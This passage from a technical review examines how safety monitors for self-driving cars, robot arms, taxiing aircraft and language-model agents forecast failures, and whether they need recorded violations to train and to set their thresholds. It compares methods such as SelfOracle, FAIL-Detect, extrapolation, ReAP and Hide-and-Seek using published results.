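The overall improvement comes entirely from the easy scenarios. The score fell slightly in the others, where help from training on failures matters most. The extreme scenarios may contain dangers that the list of failures doesn't cover, though the table isn't enough to confirm this. An average gain in a new environment can therefore hide losses in its most dangerous scenarios.

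Stoler and colleagues drew their traffic scenes and crash examples from real life but tested the driving agents in simulation. Their results therefore support using real crashes to guide a simulator, but do not show how the agents would drive a real car.

Developers can also avoid part of the problem by searching real recordings for danger. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) argue in *SafeShift* that simulated road users behave artificially and that simulators get some of the physics wrong. They looked for hidden danger in a large public collection of real traffic recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company. For each road user, their program calculates what would have happened if that person had continued along the lane at the same speed. Suppose a driver brakes early for a merging lorry and the two never come close. The recording looks uneventful, but the calculation shows a collision,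 so the scene gets a high danger score. They set aside the most dangerous scenes to test models that predict where road users will go. A change to the models' training cut collisions in the predicted paths by an average of 10%.

Real recordings can also be used to check a forecaster trained in a simulator, and the check needs few violations. Suppose the forecaster catches 90% of simulated violations, and an engineer tries it on 20 independent real ones with the same warning threshold. If it were equally good at both, it would catch 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A result that low would be strong evidence that the simulated violations differ from the real ones in ways that affect the forecaster. A result of 18 would be reassuring about common kinds of failure, but 20 violations are too few to learn much about rare ones.

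## Can a forecaster be trained without recorded violations?

A forecaster can be trained without recorded violations, although they often help. Some monitors learn only what normal operation looks like and warn of departures from it, while others project the system's recent motion forward. In robot experiments from 2026, the best monitors trained on both successes and failures combined accuracy and early warning better than those trained on successes alone. But some monitors trained only on successes were just as accurate, and carelessly labelled failures brought no clear benefit. However a monitor is trained, developers need real violations to limit how many it misses and to measure how many it catches.

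### Learning what normal looks like

A monitor trained only on safe recordings can score each new moment by how unfamiliar it is. It treats anything unfamiliar enough as dangerous, so nobody has to decide which violations to collect.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early forecaster for self-driving cars that trains without recorded violations. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a camera image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The autoencoder trains on the same images as the driving network. It rebuilds unfamiliar road scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so the error in the rebuilt image indicates how unfamiliar the scene is. SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to these errors during normal driving and warns when an error is improbably large.

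The researchers tested it in the Udacity simulator, where they changed the time of day and added rain and snow. It raised false alarms 1% of the time in normal conditions. On a score similar to average precision, it did about twice as well as DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking whether input images are valid. They also published 765 labelled episodes in which a car crashed or left the road, which they collected to test such monitors rather than train them.

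The main criticism of SelfOracle, described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that it ignores what happens inside the driving network. SelfOracle's autoencoder and the driving network share only their training images. The driving network may therefore make errors on a scene that the autoencoder reconstructs accurately, or handle well a scene that it reconstructs poorly.

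### A robot monitor that trains on successes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, applied the same idea to robot arms that learn tasks by imitating people. They argue that robots fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of each. For example, one robot that had to put a square on a peg sometimes dropped it early or late, left it tilted on the peg, or never picked it up.

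Their method, FAIL-Detect, has four steps:

1. Train a network on successful runs to turn the robot's camera images and joint positions into a single score for unfamiliarity.
2. Compute the score throughout a separate set of successful runs.
3. Set a threshold for each moment of the task, high enough that a new successful run has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of staying below it from start to finish.
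4. Raise an alarm as soon as the score goes above the threshold.

The threshold changes over time because successful runs differ more from one another at some moments than at others.

The researchers compared several scores. The best overall, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up farther from the centre of the curve than familiar ones, so the score is the squared distance from the centre. Another score, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The first has fixed random settings, and the second learns to copy the first's output on successful runs. The score is the size of the mismatch between their outputs, which grows when the input is unlike anything in those runs.

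The simulated tests covered four tasks, including hanging up a tool and passing a hammer from one arm to the other. Real robots folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. In some tests the researchers changed the conditions, for example by raising the camera 10 centimetres mid-run or by crumpling the towel and laying a spatula beside it.

FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (the share of failures detected) and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, so random guessing would get 50% however common failures are. Both FAIL-Detect figures use whichever detection score worked best in each setting, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

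An accuracy of 76% is well above chance, but where failures are rare, most of the monitor's warnings would be false. For example, if 5% of runs fail, and the monitor catches 76% of those and raises false alarms in 24% of successful runs, only 14% of its warnings are correct.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

FAIL-Detect's false alarms show the main weakness of this approach. When the researchers set the thresholds in familiar conditions and then changed the conditions on the real robots, most versions became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. Setting the threshold on successful runs from the new conditions was meant to correct the problem, but a developer can do so only after encountering those conditions.

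The opposite error, failing to warn of a real danger, is more dangerous. When a car approaches a stationary lorry at normal speed, its camera records an ordinary road until shortly before the car has to brake. Each image may resemble the training images even though the car is about to crash.

A common failure can also be learned as normal behaviour. For example, an autoencoder trained on all the taxiing recordings would learn following the phantom line as part of normal taxiing. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the violations before training. That is easy when the safety metric identifies them automatically, but even a "normal-only" method needs a way to recognise violations.

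Robot failures are also an imperfect substitute for safety violations, because some of them, such as a badly folded towel, endanger nobody. A forecaster has to warn before the robot drops an object, but FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy counts an alarm as correct even if it comes after the drop.

### Extending the recent motion

Another approach uses no training recordings. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve to the system's last few positions, extends it, and checks whether the extended curve breaks the safety requirement. This method requires observing the system's state but not knowing how its controller works.

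In its simplest form the curve is a straight line, which assumes that the current speed will continue. A better approximation adds acceleration:

x(t + s) ≈ x(t) + v × s + ½ × a × s²

The monitor estimates the speed v from the last two positions and the acceleration a from the last three. With readings one second apart,

v = x(t) − x(t−1), and a = x(t) − 2x(t−1) + x(t−2).

Further terms would use more past positions.

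In the invented taxi run from the first section, the aircraft's last three distances from the centreline were 2.8, 3.3 and 3.8 metres. This gives v = 0.5 and a = 0, so the monitor forecasts 4.3, 4.8 and 5.3 metres. Its warning of a violation is correct if the aircraft then reaches 4.3, 4.7 and 5.1 metres, as it does in the second section.

One second earlier, the last three distances were 2.4, 2.8 and 3.3 metres, so a was 0.1. The curve would have forecast 3.85, 4.5 and 5.25 metres over the next three seconds and raised a false alarm, because the acceleration didn't last and the aircraft was still inside the limit three seconds later. A straight line would have forecast 4.8 metres at three seconds and raised no alarm.

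Henzinger and colleagues prove a limit on the error. It requires the path to be smooth. If the formula uses terms up to power l, the path must have l + 1 continuous derivatives, so even a straight-line forecast requires the acceleration to change without jumps. For readings τ seconds apart, the error m readings ahead is at most of the order of

(mτ)^(l+1) + τ

The first part comes from the terms the formula leaves out, and it grows quickly with the length of the forecast. The second comes from estimating speed and acceleration from readings taken some time apart. Suppose the aircraft accelerates sideways at a constant 0.1 metres per second squared. A straight-line forecast three seconds ahead would underestimate the sideways distance by 0.6 metres. Ignoring the acceleration accounts for 0.45 metres of that, and the rest comes from using the average speed over the last second, which is lower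 than the current speed.

To calculate the bound in metres, an engineer must know how sharply the path could bend in the next few seconds, which the past positions don't show. If a steering network suddenly misreads a shadow, the path can bend in a way that the earlier motion didn't suggest. The method still gives a forecast when the path isn't smooth, but the bound no longer applies.

Measurement errors also make forecasts less accurate. If each position reading is independently off by 10 centimetres, that alone typically puts a three-second straight-line forecast off by half a metre, or about 1.5 metres if the forecast includes the acceleration term. Taking readings more often doesn't solve this, because the same measurement error then has a larger effect on the estimated speed. An engineer would have to smooth the readings first.

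The researchers tested the method on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that had to stay at least half a metre from the edges of the track. Some of its controllers followed a planned path smoothly, while others steered toward the widest gap and moved more abruptly. The table compares a straight-line forecast, which traffic engineers call time-to-collision, with the curved one. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments that each forecast wrongly flagged.

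| Controller and forecast length | Recall, line | Recall, curve | False alarms, line | False alarms, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 0.954 | 0.999 | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Planned path, 1 s | 0.870 | 0.991 | 23.6% | 9.9% |
| Widest gap, 0.5 s | 0.808 | 0.993 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Widest gap, 1 s | 0.911 | 0.997 | 19.8% | 26.2% |

The curve caught more violations whether the car moved smoothly or abruptly, but it raised fewer false alarms when the car moved smoothly and more when it moved abruptly. Forecasting one second ahead instead of half a second made false alarms several times more common in every case.

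These recall figures probably make the task look easier than it is. For each controller, the number of unsafe moments is the same for both forecast lengths, which suggests the count includes moments when the car was already too close to the edge. The warning times are more informative, because the researchers measured them from when the car first became unsafe. With half-second forecasts, the curve gave an average warning of at least 0.47 seconds, close to the maximum possible.

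So extrapolation can forecast a smooth drift over a short period without any recorded violations. But one second is well short of the three seconds a human driver needs to take over. Extrapolation also doesn't use the scenario or the steering network's outputs, which might give earlier signs of trouble. As a baseline for the taxiing study, it would probably be harder to beat for distance than for heading.

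### Near misses and crashes that did not happen

Developers can also train a forecaster on near misses. Li and colleagues argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that training on crashes alone wastes most of the available information about danger. Over millions of miles, SHRP 2, a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving, captured thousands of near-crashes but at most one or two thousand crashes, most of them minor.

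They propose that developers add near misses to the training data when a model estimates that a crash was likely enough. Developers would also simulate what could have happened if a driver, a vehicle or the road had been slightly different.

For example, suppose a car travelling at 15 metres a second brakes and stops 3 metres behind a lorry. Had the driver reacted 0.3 seconds later, the car would have travelled another 4.5 metres before braking and hit the lorry. If one driver in ten would have been that slow, a developer could label the scene with a crash probability of 0.1 instead of zero. A thousand such scenes, none with an actual crash, would represent 100 expected crashes.

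The labels are only as accurate as the estimate of one in ten. Li and colleagues note that people react to emergencies in very different ways. Some brake and others swerve or freeze, and their reaction can determine whether they crash. Current simulators also tend to vary conditions independently, which makes some combinations too rare. Real rain causes slippery roads and poor visibility at the same time, but if each occurs independently in 1% of simulated drives, they will occur together in only one drive out of 10,000.

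Near misses can't replace crashes when the goal is to estimate how often crashes happen. Suppose a fleet records 2,000 dangerous situations, 100 of which end in a crash. The rate of dangerous situations then has a relative error of about 2%, but the share that end in a crash has a relative error of almost 10%. Multiplying the rate by the share gives a crash rate with a relative error of 10%, the same as counting only the 100 crashes.

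Near misses are more useful for learning which circumstances lead to danger. With 2,000 examples instead of 100, the error falls by a factor of about 4.5 if near misses and crashes arise in the same way. Li and colleagues are cautious about linking the two, writing that there is no agreed threshold at which a short time to collision signals real danger, and that countless situations with less than 1.5 seconds to spare end safely. They think near-miss measures can rank situations by severity but can't reliably give the absolute risk.

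The case for near misses is stronger in the taxiing study. A crash changes a car's motion abruptly, but an aircraft moves much the same on either side of the 5-metre limit, so a run that stays just inside the limit can be almost as useful for training a forecaster as one that crosses it. Developers may need few violations if enough runs come that close, but nobody has tested this on the taxiing recordings.

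### Monitors trained with and without failures

Two robot studies from 2026 compare the two kinds of monitor, but neither trains the same monitor on two datasets that differ only in whether they include failures.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on successful and failed runs. One part of the monitor estimates the danger in the current camera images. The other predicts the state of the scene after the robot's next planned movement and estimates the danger of that state. The monitor raises an alarm if either estimate crosses its threshold.

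They compared it with several others. RND and LogpZO were trained only on successful runs. FIPER also checks for departures from successful runs, and measures how uncertain the robot is about its next action. SAFE-MLP, a small neural network, was trained on successes and failures. The researchers set the final thresholds on successful runs, but chose among threshold methods using a separate set of runs that probably included failures.

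The table gives balanced accuracy and a time-weighted version that gives more credit for earlier alarms. Under the second measure, a failure caught a quarter of the way through a run scores 0.75, and a missed one scores zero. Each row is a different robot control model. All the simulated tasks in the first four rows also appeared in training.

| Control model | RND (no failures) | FIPER (no failures) | SAFE-MLP (failures) | ReAP (failures) | Time-weighted, best without failures | Time-weighted, ReAP |
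|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.715 | 0.808 | 0.687 | 0.770 | 0.584 | 0.701 |
| π0 | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.751 | 0.780 |
| π0.5 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.668 | 0.785 | 0.667 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.585 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.779 | 0.545 | 0.651 |
| OpenVLA, unseen tasks | 0.661 | 0.600 | 0.653 | 0.677 | 0.552 | 0.568 |

In three of the first four rows, a monitor trained without failures had the highest balanced accuracy, though its lead was narrow for π0. ReAP led by a wide margin for Fast-WAM and had the best time-weighted score throughout.

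ReAP's advantage was mostly in timing. For OpenVLA, its alarms came before the failure began by an average of 8% of the run's length, while RND's came 14% after and FIPER's 49% after. An AI model estimated when each failure began, so these times are approximate. Failure data may explain only part of ReAP's lead, because ReAP is also designed to predict ahead and uses camera images, while RND uses signals from inside the control model.

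RND and SAFE-MLP are easier to compare because both use the control model's internal signals. RND had the higher balanced accuracy for all four models, while SAFE-MLP had the better time-weighted score for three. Training on failures apparently led to earlier alarms but somewhat lower accuracy.

Even that result depends on how the researchers labelled the failures. SAFE-MLP's original labels marked every moment of a failed run as a failure, but the researchers changed them so that the danger rose steadily over the run. With the original labels, SAFE-MLP's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA was 0.797 instead of 0.687, above RND's 0.715. But its alarms came so late that its time-weighted score dropped from 0.622 to 0.498.

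The monitors scored about the same on tasks that were missing from the training data. ReAP scored 0.016 higher than RND, but its own score varied by 0.07 between repetitions. The test used only three unseen tasks, so it can't show that failure data never transfers. Liu and colleagues also set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks, so the tasks weren't completely new to the monitors.

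The second study, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a larger benefit. Most of a failed run may look normal, so its monitor, Hide-and-Seek, learns from the moment it scores as most suspicious in each run, and nobody has to mark when a failure began. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. It also pushes the average score after the sharpest rise in a failed run above the average before it.

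The researchers in this study also gave failure data to several methods that normally train only on successes. For RND and LogpZO, for example, they trained one model on successful runs and another on failed ones, then subtracted the two scores. The methods that used no failure data measured the control model's uncertainty, usually by sampling several actions and checking how much they differed. The table compares the best of these methods in each row with the two strongest monitors trained on failures.

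| Control model and tasks | Best without failures | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, seen | 0.665 | 0.823 | 0.852 |
| OpenVLA, unseen | 0.671 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, seen | 0.691 | 0.870 | 0.885 |
| π0, unseen | 0.732 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, seen | 0.629 | 0.788 | 0.856 |
| π0.5, unseen | 0.591 | 0.641 | 0.713 |

Hide-and-Seek beats the best method trained without failures by 0.12 to 0.23, and its lead persists on unseen tasks. This suggests that training on failures from some tasks can prepare a monitor for failures on others. Judging by the overall success rates, Hide-and-Seek needed few failed training runs, a little over 100 for OpenVLA and only about 35 for π0.

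But the comparison probably overstates the value of failure data, because the study included no monitor that learned normal behaviour from successes alone. In the ReAP study, such monitors were usually more accurate than those that measured only the robot's uncertainty. Both studies tested RND and LogpZO with OpenVLA on the same set of tasks. RND scored 0.715 without failures in one study and 0.526 with them in the other, while LogpZO scored 0.531 without them and 0.658 with them. The recordings and thresholds also differed, so neither change in score can be attributed to the failures alone.

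In another experiment, Park and colleagues kept the same failed runs but labelled every moment in them as a failure. Balanced accuracy fell by 19 percentage points for both OpenVLA and π0, to about 0.65 and 0.70 respectively, which is roughly the level of the best methods that used no failures. In this study, recorded failures were useful only when the training method could find the part of the run that had gone wrong.

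Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, monitored language-model agents that handled airline and retail customer requests. Their detector measured how far an agent's internal signals were from those in 64 successful runs, and it ranked a failed run above a successful one 79% of the time. Combining this measure with two other signals raised the figure to 85.9%, and using labelled failures to choose the weights raised it only to 86.2%. For failures that produced no tool error, the figure for the detector alone was only 62%.

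### What still takes real violations

With only safe recordings, a developer can limit a monitor's false alarms by choosing a threshold that, say, 95% of safe runs stay below. But those recordings don't show how high the score goes before a violation, so the developer can't tell from them how many violations the monitor would miss. Two monitors with the same false alarm rate could differ greatly, with one catching nearly every violation and the other hardly any.

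In the ReAP experiments, the researchers set thresholds for RND, LogpZO and ReAP on successful OpenVLA runs, allowing each the same nominal rates of false alarms. Of 75 failures, RND caught 50 on average, LogpZO 23 and ReAP 61. Successful runs alone, however many, would not have revealed these differences.

To bound the miss rate, a developer has to set the threshold using examples of violations. About 20 are enough for an average miss rate of 5% if they resemble future violations. This applies whether the forecaster is an autoencoder, an extrapolated curve or a neural network trained on thousands of crashes. Extrapolation is a partial exception, because an engineer who knows how sharply the path can bend can calculate the maximum error. Adding that error to every forecast rules out misses within the forecast period, but it may cause many false alarms.

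Measuring recall also requires violations that were not used for training or for setting the threshold. Some are already available for cars. Jiao and colleagues have reconstructed vehicle paths in crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 and the earlier 100-Car study, as cited in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026). Developers of a new aircraft or steering network will usually have to produce their own violations in a simulator.

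A developer with only 50 independent violations may therefore do better not to train on them. The developer could use 20 to set the threshold and 30 to measure recall. If the monitor caught 27 of the 30, its true recall would probably be between 74% and 97%. Training on half of the 50 might improve the monitor, but too few would remain to measure the improvement.
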